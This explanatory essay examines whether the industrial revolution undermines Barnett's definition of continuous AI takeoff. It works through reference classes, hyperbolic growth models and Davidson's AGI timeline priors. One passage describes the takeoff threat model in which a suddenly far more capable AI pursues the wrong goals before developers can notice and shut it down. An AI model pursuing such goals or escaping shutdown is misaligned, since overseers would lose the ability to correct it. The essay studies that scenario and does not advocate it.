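# Extrapolating past progress: reference classes, the industrial revolution and continuous takeoff

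## What continuous takeoff means and why the industrial revolution is a problem for it

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it, along with the changes in the rest of the world during that time. Researchers disagree about its speed and shape. Some expect a sudden jump, in which one project finds something the others lack and its system far surpasses all others. Others expect AI to keep improving much as it has so far, perhaps very fast, but along a path that someone could have predicted from the earlier trend. This second view is called continuous takeoff. It relies on extrapolating past progress into the future, so it is only as clear as the phrase "past progress". The history of economic growth gives good reason to worry that the phrase is unclear.

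### Barnett's definition

In *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, an October 2019 post on the forum LessWrong, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting, defined a continuous takeoff as one in which the development of powerful AI runs "roughly in line with what we would have expected by extrapolating from past progress". In other words, he wrote, there is "no point at which a single project lunges forward in development" and builds an AI much more competent than any before it.

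Many people at the time called this position "slow" or "soft" takeoff. Barnett thought those words drew attention to the wrong thing. In his view, whether single projects break earlier technological trends and gain abilities that are highly unusual by past standards matters more than how many years pass between artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system about as capable as a person across most intellectual work) and superintelligence.

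Barnett illustrated this with generative adversarial networks (GANs), programs that learn to make images by training two neural networks against each other. In 2014 GANs produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces, and by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones. Each paper made small improvements on the last and used more computing power, so Barnett counted the progress as continuous even though it took only about four years. He expected video to follow the same trend, from short, low-resolution clips to high definition, so a high-definition GAN video in late 2019 would have been surprising.

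People kept confusing "slow" with "continuous" after the post. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress*, from February 2020, again distinguished discontinuous progress from progress that is fast but continuous. A later post, *slow takeoff is a terrible term for maybe even faster*, suggests that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one. If AI helps develop AI throughout, the gains compound early, whereas a sharp takeoff tends to mean that AI contributed little to its own development until near the end.

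### The objection from the industrial revolution

In February 2020, Barnett catalogued definitions of takeoff in *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* and raised a problem with his own definition, of continuous takeoff. The economist Robin Hanson sees history as a series of growth modes, long periods of roughly exponential growth, each faster than the last. If Hanson is right, Barnett wrote, continuous takeoff "as plainly defined is in trouble". Technology advanced much faster from 1800 to 1900 than from 1700 to 1800, so anyone who extrapolated from the eighteenth century without foreseeing the industrial revolution would have underestimated progress in the nineteenth. Barnett concluded that extrapolation is hard because the forecast depends on the reference class, the set of past cases or stretch of past data on which it is based.

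The industrial revolution began in Britain a little more than two centuries ago and then spread to other countries, turning scattered inventions into a continuing stream of them. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025) recounts that before it, incomes in Britain and Sweden rose and fell for four hundred years with almost no overall growth, despite the printing press and other important inventions. Over the past 200 years, income per person in both countries has grown by around 1.5% a year. The economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes the change partly to science, because people increasingly understood why their techniques worked, not just that they did, and could therefore improve them.

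Barnett gave no figures for his two centuries, but economic historians have some for England. *When Did Growth Begin* (Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson, 2021) estimates that productivity (roughly, how much an economy produces from given inputs) grew by 2% per decade between 1600 and 1800 and by 5% per decade between 1810 and 1860. Someone in 1810 who knew the first figure exactly and extended it for fifty years would have forecast a rise of about 10%, when the actual rise was about 28%. A forecaster in 1600 would have done no better, since the published version of the paper (Bouscasse et al., 2025) puts English productivity growth before that date at zero.

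The size of the forecaster's error also depends on what they were tracking. Growth in total output accelerated too, but Bouscasse and colleagues attribute much of that acceleration to structural change, as land became less important in production, rather than to faster productivity growth. So "progress" in Barnett's sentence could refer to at least two quantities, total output and productivity, which have somewhat different histories. He was talking about a third, technology, which is harder to measure than either.

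The objection requires only one large acceleration that could not have been predicted from earlier data, not Hanson's whole theory. There may have been two such accelerations. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, describes both the agricultural and the industrial revolutions as developments that people hardly foresaw.

Barnett inherited the gap from Katja Grace, whose definition he inverted to get his own. Her research group, AI Impacts, counts an advance as a discontinuity when it pushes some measure of progress well above what extrapolation would predict. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* states, "We use judgment to decide how to extrapolate past progress." Extrapolating the ratings of chess programs over a few decades takes fairly little judgment, but for the world economy over several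 centuries, that judgment may determine whether growth counts as continuous. The GAN example also depends on a choice of trend, because it covers about four years and a single technique. Measured against several decades of machine-made pictures, the same four years might look abrupt.

### Two claims in one definition

Barnett's 2019 definition joined two different claims with "that is", as if they were the same. One is that AI stays near the path forecast from past progress, and the other is that no project leaps far ahead of everything that came before it. When he restated the definition in 2020, he kept only the claim about forecasts, which is the one that the industrial revolution threatens.

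The industrial revolution looks continuous on Barnett's wording about projects but looks like a break on his wording about forecasts. It took decades and involved a great many inventors and firms, and no single workshop produced it. Yet it was well off the trend forecast from eighteenth-century growth rates. Barnett had himself used the period as an example of gradual change in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*. He observed that rifles gave the nations that could manufacture them a large advantage over those that could not, although each decade produced only slightly better rifles.

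Large jumps can also be consistent with continuous progress. If an ability doubles every year and the leading developer releases a new system every three years, each release is eight times as good as the one before. That is a big jump by ordinary standards, but every release is exactly on the trend.

It matters which half one keeps, because people want continuity for different reasons. Barnett's own reason was safety. If each new AI is only slightly better than its predecessors, including the AIs that developers use to monitor it, then developers can notice a system that pursues the wrong goals, shut it down and learn from the failure. If one system suddenly becomes far more competent than everything around it, they have to get its values right the first time. This argument needs small steps between successive systems. It doesn't need anyone to have predicted the trend. (It probably also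 needs some calendar time, which Barnett was inclined to set aside: a long series of small steps gives little room for repairs if the whole series takes a week.)

By contrast, a government deciding today what to prepare for in ten years depends on the forecast. Even small steps would leave it unprepared if they came much faster than expected.

### Growth rates, doubling times and three kinds of curve

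Whether something is on trend depends on what kind of curve the trend is. A growth rate is the percentage by which a quantity rises in a given period. Dividing 70 by that percentage gives the approximate doubling time, which is the number of periods the quantity takes to double at that rate. At 1.5% a year, income doubles in about 47 years. English productivity would have taken about 350 years to double at 2% per decade, and about 140 years at 5%.

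Suppose an economy's output was 100 when records began and 200 ten years later. Three simple curves pass through both points.

With linear growth, output rises by the same amount each year, here 10. The percentage growth rate therefore falls as output grows, so the first doubling takes ten years and the next takes twenty. With exponential growth, the percentage rate stays the same, here about 7.2% a year, and every doubling takes ten years. With hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises as output grows. The first doubling takes ten years, the next five, the next two and a half, and so on. Those intervals add up to twenty years, so the curve reaches infinity in year 20.

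| Year | Linear | Exponential | Hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 5 | 150 | 141 | 133 |
| 10 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 250 | 283 | 400 |
| 19 | 290 | 373 | 2,000 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 | infinite |

The curves are hard to tell apart over the first ten years. In year 5 the highest is about 13% above the lowest, while the world population estimate Roodman uses for 1700 has a stated uncertainty of 25% either way. Nine years after the record ends, the hyperbolic forecast is more than five times the exponential one. An observer who sees output reach 400 in year 15 will call it a sharp break if they took the exponential curve as the trend, but continuous if they took the hyperbolic one.

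All three curves are cases of one formula, which Roodman uses for the very long run:

g = s·y^B

Here g is the growth rate, y is the level of output and s is a constant. The exponent B determines how the growth rate changes with the size of the economy. When B = 0, y^B is always 1, so g = s and growth is exponential. When B is greater than 0, a larger economy grows faster in percentage terms, and each doubling of output multiplies the growth rate by 2^B. In the hyperbolic column B is 1, so the growth rate doubles whenever output does, from 5% a year at the start to 10% in year 10 and 20% in year 15. If B were one half, output would have to quadruple for the growth rate to double. When B is negative, the growth rate falls as the economy gets larger, as in the linear column, where B is −1.

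For any B above 0, the curve reaches infinity after 1/(B × g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. In the table, that is 1/(1 × 0.05), or 20 years. Real output can't become infinite, so one reading Roodman offers is to take such a curve as a guide to direction. Output may grow enormously even if the formula doesn't hold to the end. Growth whose percentage rate keeps rising is called superexponential, and it need not end in infinity. The demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model, for instance, produces curves that grow ever faster but stay finite at every date.

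The formula restates Barnett's problem in terms of a single number, B. A forecaster in 1800 who assumed B = 0 would have projected a constant growth rate, so any lasting acceleration would have been a departure from trend. If the forecaster had instead assumed a B above 0, they would have expected growth to speed up, and only the size of the speedup could have surprised them.

### What the objection leaves open

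Choosing which past trend to extend is as awkward for forecasters now as it was in 1800. Davidson (2021) points out in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* that output per person in the most advanced economies has grown at a constant rate for 150 years, while gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year) has accelerated greatly over the last 10,000. Extending the 150-year trend suggests a future much like the present, while extending the 10,000-year one suggests that growth could speed up again.

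How serious a problem the industrial revolution is for Barnett's definition depends on whether it broke from the earlier trend. If a single accelerating curve fits the whole record, the forecaster of 1800 used the wrong curve, and the definition needs only a better rule for extrapolation. The evidence for such a curve is not clear-cut. In the companion essay *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) fitted a model that allows for acceleration to data ending in 1700, and world output in 1820 was still at the 95th percentile of its forecasts.

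If the industrial revolution was a break from the earlier trend, a useful definition of "continuous" would have to distinguish a speed-up spread over decades and thousands of workshops from a leap by one project, even when extending that trend would have predicted neither.

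## How the choice of reference class changes a forecast

Barnett's trouble with the phrase "past progress" is an example of a much older problem in probability theory, which philosophers call the reference class problem. Any single event belongs to many classes of events with different frequencies, so anyone estimating its probability has to choose a class.

### One case, many classes

In *The Logic of Chance* (1866), the logician John Venn illustrated the problem with a man named John Smith, who is English, has tuberculosis and is wondering whether to move to Madeira. Suppose the move harms nine out of ten English people but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. Both figures can be true, so whether Smith should go depends on whether he is classed as English or as a tuberculosis patient.

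The natural reply is to look up what happened to English people with tuberculosis. Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher of science, recommended roughly this approach, using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Sometimes no single class is the narrowest, because a doctor may have good records for English people and for tuberculosis patients, but none for people who are both. Even when the records allow narrowing, it is hard to know when to stop. Adding Smith's age, his occupation and the state of his lungs makes the remaining cases more like his, but each addition leaves fewer of them. Eventually the class contains only Smith, whose outcome the doctor is trying to predict.

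*The reference class problem is your problem too* (Hájek 2007) argues that the problem affects every interpretation of probability that gives real guidance, not just the frequency theory that Venn and Reichenbach held. Someone who counts equally possible cases must decide how to divide up the possibilities. Someone who thinks of probability as the support that evidence gives to a hypothesis must decide which evidence to include, and someone who thinks of it as a physical tendency must decide which features of the situation produce the tendency. A theory that treats probabilities as just personal degrees of belief can avoid the problem, but only by allowing any consistent set of beliefs, and then it doesn't explain why anyone should act on them.

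Hájek's partial remedy is to treat all probability as conditional. The probability that Smith benefits given that he is English and the probability that he benefits given that he has tuberculosis are different quantities, so they don't contradict each other. Hájek concedes that a practical problem remains, because Smith still has to decide whether to get on the boat.

Barnett's definition has the same gap, because it refers to "what we would have expected" without specifying which past record the expectation is based on. The growth we would expect in the nineteenth century from the record since 1700 differs from what we would expect from the record since the first farms.

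The philosopher Nelson Goodman showed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that predictions can conflict even when everyone agrees on the past cases. He defined "grue" as green if examined before a certain future date, and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit the record equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after that date will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue.

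Likewise, eighteenth-century output fits a constant slow growth rate, a constant slow rate that jumps in 1800, and a rate that rises gradually as the economy grows. The second looks as contrived as "grue", but the third doesn't. Goodman advised preferring the terms that people have used successfully in earlier predictions. That works for emeralds, but in 1800 it would probably have favored slow growth, because predictions of slow growth had been right for centuries.

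### The outside view and where it works

People can still make good forecasts from past frequencies. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993) that decision makers tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. They called this taking an inside view, in which the forecaster starts from the plan and imagines how it will unfold. Someone taking the outside view ignores most of the plan's details and asks how similar cases turned out.

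*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) retells Kahneman's favorite example, which came from his own work on a team writing a school curriculum in Israel. The team members each wrote down an estimate of how long the job would take, ranging from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how long comparable teams had needed. The expert realized that about 40% of them had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. He also thought his own team was slightly below average. The team carried on and finished eight years later, and schools rarely used the curriculum.

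The expert already knew all of this when he made his first guess. Kahneman admits in McKinsey Quarterly that the expert's quick survey was hardly scientific, but it accounted for problems that the plan left out. A big project can go wrong in many ways, each too improbable to plan for, yet the chance that at least one will happen is high. Past completion times include the delays caused by such problems, so a forecaster doesn't have to list them.

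Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large infrastructure projects, turned the idea into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar finished projects, works out the distribution of their results, and places the new project in that distribution. The class must be large enough to be statistically meaningful and narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. According to *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), finding such a class "involves both art and science".

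In Flyvbjerg's data, rail projects cost an average of 44.7% more than forecast, bridges and tunnels 33.8% more, and roads 20.4% more. None of the several hundred forecasts he and his colleagues had reviewed was a reference class forecast. The British government adopted the method for large transport projects in 2004, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2016* (2016) lists the Netherlands, Hong Kong, Denmark and Switzerland among its later users.

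Even here, the choice of reference class changes the forecast slightly. A railway tunnel budgeted at $1 billion should cost about $1.45 billion if classed as a rail project and about $1.34 billion if classed as a tunnel. Both forecasts exceed the budget, and they differ by about 8%.

The errors were also stable. Forecasts did not become more accurate over the 70 years for which Flyvbjerg had cost data. The method depends on this stability, because a distribution of past errors is a good guide only if the next error comes from the same distribution. World growth rates have not been stable in this way, and Barnett's objection depends on that instability.

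A transport ministry also has the advantage of making many forecasts. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that the problem becomes easier for someone who predicts many cases at once, because statistical methods can then reduce errors across the whole set. These methods still don't determine the right probability for any individual case. A ministry budgeting for a hundred railways can tolerate that limit, but someone forecasting a single transition of the whole world economy has no larger set of cases across which to reduce errors.

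### Why a unique transition is harder

People who call their own case unique are often wrong. Flyvbjerg named this "uniqueness bias", and *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than other managers, possibly because they think they have nothing to learn from others. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) attributes the bias partly to people confusing local uniqueness with global uniqueness. For example, a project can be the first of its kind in California and still resemble projects elsewhere. People who claim that nothing in history resembles advanced AI may be making the same mistake.

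For a change in the growth of the whole world, however, comparable cases can only come from the past, and the usual candidates are the farming and industrial revolutions. Two cases can't give much of a distribution, and these two differ greatly in length and cause. Adding every country that later industrialized would lengthen the list without adding much evidence, because those countries could copy what Britain had already done.

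Flyvbjerg acknowledges that the outside view may miss outcomes without historical precedent, and that the right reference class is harder to choose for new and unfamiliar technologies. He can treat both as minor exceptions because most projects use well-known technology. But they were central to forecasting the industrial revolution in 1800, when there was at best one precedent, the spread of farming thousands of years earlier.

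Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, begins *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) with someone's remark that only the outside view can help us understand an AGI takeoff, since nobody has seen one. He thinks this is backwards, because the outside view would be much more useful if we had already seen plenty of takeoffs.

Kokotajlo's larger complaint is that the term "outside view" has come to cover too much. He had heard people use it for reference class forecasting, extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts and distrusting claims that sound weird, among other things. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The outside view is respected because of experiments and forecasting tournaments that support reference classes, and he objects to people using that reputation to justify the other methods. He also accepts a point from Eliezer Yudkowsky,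 a long-time writer on AI risk, that much so-called reference class forecasting is just analogy. A real reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity. Kokotajlo advises dropping the term and naming the specific method instead.

One reviewer of the post disagreed, arguing that people misuse many useful words and that asking "which outside view do you mean?" would be enough. Another reader kept the term for reasoning from patterns, as opposed to reasoning from mechanisms, but agreed that applying it to Hanson's sequence of farming, industry and AI had overstated the strength of the argument. That seems right, because although a sequence of two or three growth modes may be suggestive, the success of cost forecasts for hundreds of railways is no evidence that extrapolating from that sequence is reliable.

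Forecasters also face a problem they call reference class tennis, in which each side picks the class that supports the forecast it already favored. One person says AI belongs with electricity and computers, which did not push growth in the richest countries above its usual rate. Another says it belongs with farming and industry, which changed growth everywhere. They have no rule that would settle which class to use.

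Good forecasters can get useful starting points from past frequencies even when an event fits many reference classes. They did so in tournaments run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, where people predicted political and economic events and every question could have gone into dozens of classes. But most of those questions concerned the next few months or years, and many had plenty of close precedents, so the tournaments are only weak evidence that the choice of class is manageable for a world transition.

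A better defense is that a forecaster can use several classes, give more weight to those that seem more relevant, and show how the forecast changes with the weights. Choosing the weights still takes judgment, and Kokotajlo warns that Tetlock's results don't support mixing several methods with intuitive weights. But if the forecaster writes down the weights, a critic can at least object to a particular number.

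### Four choices inside a trend forecast

A forecaster who extends a trend uses earlier stretches of a series of numbers as the reference class for the next stretch. This looks less arbitrary than choosing among historical analogies because it needs only one series, but the forecaster still has to make at least four choices before drawing the trend line.

One choice is what to measure. The economist Bradford DeLong's estimates of world output going back to prehistory come in two versions. One is closer to a measure of how much food the world could make. The other adds a bonus for new kinds of goods, so it shows faster growth. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, used the version without the bonus in his post *Hyperbolic growth* because he thought it was easier to compare with historical figures, but he noted that DeLong prefers the other. People who think antibiotics and telephones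 are a large part of progress will probably prefer it too.

The forecaster also has to choose a trend window, the span of years to which the trend is fitted. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* shows how much this can matter for a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. Using DeLong's data, the stretch from about AD 0 to 500 implies infinite output somewhere between 1700 and 2000. The stretch from 500 to 1000 implies a date around 2100, and the one from 1300 to 1950 a date late in the twentieth century. (AI data raise the same question over years instead of centuries.)

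The choice of reference class also changes the shape of the forecast curve. AI Impacts found that, over the long record, each doubling of the world economy multiplied the amount it added each year by about 2.8 to 3.4, compared with exactly 2 under exponential growth. If the growth rate g depends on the size of the economy y as g = s·y^B, this puts B between 0.5 and 0.75, so each doubling takes between 59% and 71% as long as the one before.

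Finally, the forecaster has to choose whether to track the world, one country or a single technology. World output around 1800 combined Britain, which was starting to industrialize, with a much larger population that was not, so the acceleration looks later and smoother in world data than it might in British data. Progress in a single technology can look more abrupt, because cotton spinning or image generation may change drastically in a year when the economy as a whole shows nothing unusual.

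### Forecasting from 1765 and from 1960

Christiano's list of output doublings shows how the choice of reference class changes a forecast. Starting from AD 0, he listed how long each successive doubling of the world economy took. He rounded the lengths, so they don't match the dates exactly.

| Doubling ended in | Years it took | Output compared with AD 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 1000 | 2 times |
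| 1570 | 600 | 4 times |
| 1765 | 200 | 8 times |
| 1860 | 100 | 16 times |
| 1900 | 40 | 32 times |
| 1940 | 40 | 64 times |
| 1960 | 20 | 128 times |
| 1975 | 15 | 256 times |
| 1995 | 20 | 512 times |

A hypothetical forecaster in 1765 has the first three rows of these estimates, which DeLong compiled in 2006. The latest doubling took 200 years. If the forecaster assumes the next will take as long, output should double by 1965. It had in fact grown about 16-fold by 1960, so the forecast was too low by a factor of eight.

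Even this cautious approach depends on the period the forecaster chooses. Three doublings in 1,765 years average about 588 years each. A forecaster who used that average instead of the latest figure would have predicted the next doubling for 2353.

A forecaster who notices that doublings have been getting shorter might assume that each will take half as long as the last, which is plausible given doublings of 1000, 600 and 200 years. The next three would then take 100, 50 and 25 years and end in 1865, 1915 and 1940. The real ones ended in 1860, 1900 and 1940. This forecast does remarkably well for 175 years, and it predicts the faster growth of the industrial revolution.

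After that, the forecast is far too high. The remaining predicted doublings take 12.5 years, then 6.25, and so on. All the intervals from 1765 onward add up to 200 years, so predicted output becomes infinite in 1965. By 1960, the forecast is 40 times the output of 1765, but actual output was 16 times the 1765 level.

Assuming a milder acceleration avoids the early explosion but fails to predict the industrial revolution. With AI Impacts' range for B, which comes from data that run far past 1765, output would have grown only about three- to fourfold by 1960 and would reach infinity between 2058 and 2248. The three doubling times known in 1765 shrank by slightly more than half at each step on average, and if that ratio had continued, output would have reached infinity in 1927. A small change in the assumed ratio therefore shifts the end date by decades, and nobody could have estimated the ratio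 closely from three doublings.

Here is the same exercise from 1960, when the latest doubling had taken 20 years, next to the one from 1765.

| Forecast or record | Next doubling | Second | Third | Infinite output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From 1765, steady | 1965 | 2165 | 2365 | never |
| From 1765, each half as long | 1865 | 1915 | 1940 | 1965 |
| Record after 1765 | 1860 | 1900 | 1940 | |
| From 1960, steady | 1980 | 2000 | 2020 | never |
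| From 1960, each half as long | 1970 | 1975 | 1977 | 1980 |
| Record after 1960 | 1975 | 1995 | after 2015 | |

This time the steady forecast does better, missing each of the next two doublings by only five years, while the forecast of ever shorter doublings predicts that output will explode by 1980. That assumption did well from 1765, but here it fails within two decades because growth slowed after the 1960s.

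Barnett's definition is awkward to apply here because neither a steady doubling time nor one that keeps halving makes the whole record continuous. If the trend is a steady doubling time, the industrial revolution was a huge departure from it and the decades after 1960 were ordinary. If the doubling time keeps halving, the industrial revolution arrived roughly on schedule, but output should then have exploded in the second half of the twentieth century, and it did not.

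Christiano argued that acceleration is hardly exceptional if history is counted in doublings instead of years, because about half of the doublings fall in the rapid acceleration around the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He thought acceleration would probably resume, and sketched a future in which doubling times shrink from 20 years to 10, to 5 and eventually to less than one, though he had little idea whether this would begin in 2025, 2045 or 2075. He called this extrapolation speculative, but thought it was more speculative to assume that forty years of slowing growth would continue indefinitely.

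He is right that living through a trend is no reason to extend it. But the 1960 exercise suggests caution about the alternative too. The accelerating trend had an excellent record by then, and a forecaster who extended it was wrong almost immediately.

### Davidson's semi-informative priors

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson uses several reference classes to forecast when AGI will arrive, rather than what happens to growth afterwards. He imagines someone who has been isolated since 1956, when AI research began, and has learned only how much effort went into the field and that it hasn't yet produced AGI. He then asks what probability that person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

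A standard starting point is Laplace's rule of succession, an eighteenth-century formula for estimating an unknown chance from past successes and failures. It can be applied to AGI by treating each year of research as a trial with the same unknown chance of success, and assuming at the start that every possible chance is equally likely. After 64 failed years, the chance of AGI in the next year is 1 in 66, and the chance by 2036 is about 20%.

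Davidson thinks this is much too high. The rule implies that before research began, AGI had a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten. Very few ambitious research projects have such high odds of succeeding so soon. So he replaces the 50% with a lower figure, the first-trial probability, and uses reference classes to choose it.

If the first-trial probability is 1/N and n years have failed, the chance for the next year in his preferred version is 1/(N + n). Multiplying together the chances of failure in each of the next m years gives a simple result:

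probability of success within m years = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With a first-trial probability of 1/300, 64 failures and 16 years to go, that is 16/379, or about 4.2%.

Davidson used four reference classes. He considered the most relevant to be ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is explicitly trying to build. He listed 11 successes with a median completion time of 75 years, then lowered his estimate because a list of successes leaves out the failures. Another class contains the high-impact technologies that scientific fields were pursuing in 2020. It works as a check because giving each of them too high a chance of success would imply an absurd number of breakthroughs every decade.

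Another class contains developments that transformed work and society. Davidson assumes there have been two, presumably the farming and industrial revolutions, and adjusts for technology advancing much faster per year now than it once did. This class treats the industrial revolution as a data point rather than an exception to the trend. The last class contains notable mathematical conjectures. AI Impacts had estimated that each has about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in a given year.

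| Reference class | First-trial probability | AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology a serious field is trying to build | at least 1/3000; conservative 1/300; optimistic 1/50 | at least 0.5%; 4.2%; 12% | most informative |
| High-impact technologies fields were pursuing in 2020 | below 1/100, or on stricter assumptions 1/300 | below 8.9%, or 4.2% | weakly informative |
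| Developments that transformed work and society | below 1/130 | below about 7.7% | somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | about 1/170 | about 6.4% | least informative |

The 7.7% and 6.4% follow from the formula, and the other percentages are Davidson's. The mathematical class has the best data but resembles AGI the least, while the most relevant class allows anything from 0.5% to 12%. This is again Reichenbach's difficulty of finding a class with both good statistics and close similarity to the case.

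Davidson ranked the classes but did not give them numerical weights, because he didn't find a precise formula useful. He chose a first-trial probability between 1/1000 and 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure. He called all the arguments behind this estimate fairly weak.

Davidson did calculate how the forecast depends on a different choice, the definition of a trial. Counting each calendar year as a trial gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. Counting percentage increases in total research effort gives 8%, and counting increases in the computing power used to train the largest systems gives 15%. The last two are higher because both quantities were growing quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain far more trials than the same number of past years. Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30% and put the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. After adjusting those weights for the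 failed trials so far, he arrived at about 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave results from 1% to 18%, and he says he set the weights by intuition.

The starting date, which serves as the trend window, has a fairly small effect on the forecast as long as the choice is reasonable. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, starting in 2000 gives 4.8% and starting in 1945 gives 4.1%. But one could argue that people have been trying to automate work since 5000 BC, and starting then gives 0.22%.

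Davidson answers that a year in ancient times should count as much less than one trial because it contained far less progress. He tried weighting the years by world population, by growth in world output and by growth in French output per head, which he used to track the technological frontier. The nearly 7,000 years before 1956 then count as 168, 220 or 139 trials respectively, and the probability rises more than tenfold, to about 3% in each case. Weighting the years therefore mattered much more here than the choice among three quite different measures.

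Davidson deliberately designed the method to ignore how close existing systems are to AGI, which is a large limitation. At the end of 2025, someone who thought AGI had not arrived would have had to count the previous five years as five more failures. In the calendar-year version with a first-trial probability of 1/300, this lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to about 2.9%, even though AI systems improved enormously in those five years.

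## The view that growth has followed one accelerating trend

The industrial revolution would be no problem for Barnett's definition if it continued an earlier acceleration. People who think it did can point to a mechanism that makes growth speed up as the world gets larger, and to a curve, based on that mechanism, that fits thousands of years of data fairly well.

### Kremer's feedback loop

The economist Michael Kremer set out the mechanism in 1993. More people have more ideas, better ideas let the same land feed more people, and the larger population then has still more ideas. The loop works because any number of people can use an idea at once, whereas only one farmer at a time can use a plow. A population twice as large should make about twice as many discoveries, and everyone can share them.

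Kremer adapted his model from Ronald Lee's, as Roodman explains, and simplified it by holding income per person fixed. In its simplest form it needs three assumptions. The first is that people produce output by applying technology to a fixed amount of land:

Y = A·P^α

Here Y is output, A is the level of technology and P is population. The exponent α lies between 0 and 1 because extra workers on the same land add less and less. If α is one half, four times as many people produce only twice as much.

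The second assumption comes from Thomas Malthus. When a better technique raises income above subsistence, more children survive, and the population grows until income per person has fallen back. Output is then always m·P, where m is the subsistence income. Combining this with the first equation gives

A = m·P^(1−α)

so technology determines how many people the land supports. With α at one half, doubling A quadruples the population. In percentage terms, technology grows (1−α) times as fast as population.

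The third assumption is that technology's growth rate is proportional to the number of people who might have ideas, or c·P for some constant c. Dividing by (1−α) gives the growth rate of population:

growth rate of P = k·P, where k = c/(1−α)

This is the general formula g = s·y^B with B equal to 1. Output follows the same path, because income per person doesn't change.

Because the population gains k·P² people a year, 1/P falls by exactly k every year, and the population becomes infinite when 1/P reaches zero. If the population starts at 1 and grows by 0.1% in the first year, 1/P starts at 1 and falls by 0.001 a year, so it reaches zero in year 1,000. The first doubling takes 500 years, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, as in the opening section's hyperbolic example.

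The same equation produces both the centuries of near-stagnation and the explosion that follows, so the explosion has no special cause, although someone living through this history would probably look for one.

B can differ from 1. If new ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the growth rate of technology might be c·P·A^(−φ), where a larger φ means the difficulty rises faster. B is then 1 − φ(1−α). If α is 0.5, a φ of 0.9 gives a B of 0.55, and growth keeps accelerating as long as φ is below 2.

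The assumption of constant income per person clearly fails for the last two centuries. But the loop can also run through investment, as Roodman shows with a toy economy that starts with one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to each input. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, so output grows fourfold, from 1 to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output grows ninefold, from 4 to 36. This acceleration disappears if technology improves at a fixed rate regardless of what the economy invests, as Robert Solow assumed in the standard growth model of the 1950s.

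Kremer tested his theory on population estimates going back a million years, comparing growth over each interval with the population at its start. One of his estimates of B, using data up to 1960, was 1.22, with a standard error (a measure of the estimate's likely error) of 0.11. If the growth rate were constant, B would be zero, which is about 11 standard errors below that estimate.

### A doomsday in November 2026

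The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot had published a similar curve in *Science* in November 1960. They observed that fruit flies in a bottle multiply more slowly as they get crowded, because they compete for food. Humans can communicate and cooperate, so a larger human population might be better at overcoming its environment. The authors therefore let the growth rate rise with the population, and fitted the resulting curve to 24 estimates of world population since the time of Christ. They obtained

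N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the world population and t is the year. The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a B of about 1.01, almost the same as in Kremer's simplest case. The bottom of the fraction reaches zero on 13 November 2026, which would have been von Foerster's 115th birthday, so Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Warum am 13. November 2026 die Welt doch nicht untergeht* suspects that he chose the day with a wink. The formula's typical error on past data was about 7%, and the authors gave the date an uncertainty of 5.5 years either way.

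They also claimed that earlier rulers could have estimated the date from the population evidence of their own times. Charlemagne's estimate would have been within 300 years of it, Elizabeth I's within 110 and Napoleon's within 30. If they were right, a forecaster in 1800 could have expected the acceleration, which answers the objection Barnett raised sixty years after they wrote. But they didn't show the calculation. Napoleon would also have had to think of using a hyperbola, when his contemporary Malthus assumed that an unchecked population grows at a constant rate.

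IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026) reports that the forecast was more accurate than many demographers' projections in the 1970s and 1980s. As late as 1987, Stuart Umpleby titled a paper "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The population fell below the forecast around 1993, when the formula gives about 5.6 billion.

The gap then grew rapidly. For the middle of 2025, the formula gives 131 billion people, about 16 times the 8.23 billion in StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which uses United Nations figures. For July 2026, it gives 479 billion, compared with an actual population of about 8.3 billion.

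The forecast's failure was visible in growth rates more than a decade before the population fell behind. Under the formula, the yearly growth rate is 0.99 divided by the number of years left, which gives 1.7% for 1968. Actual growth peaked that year at 2.1%, according to Roodman, and has since fallen by more than half. From about 1980 the formula required growth above 2.1%, but growth never returned to that rate.

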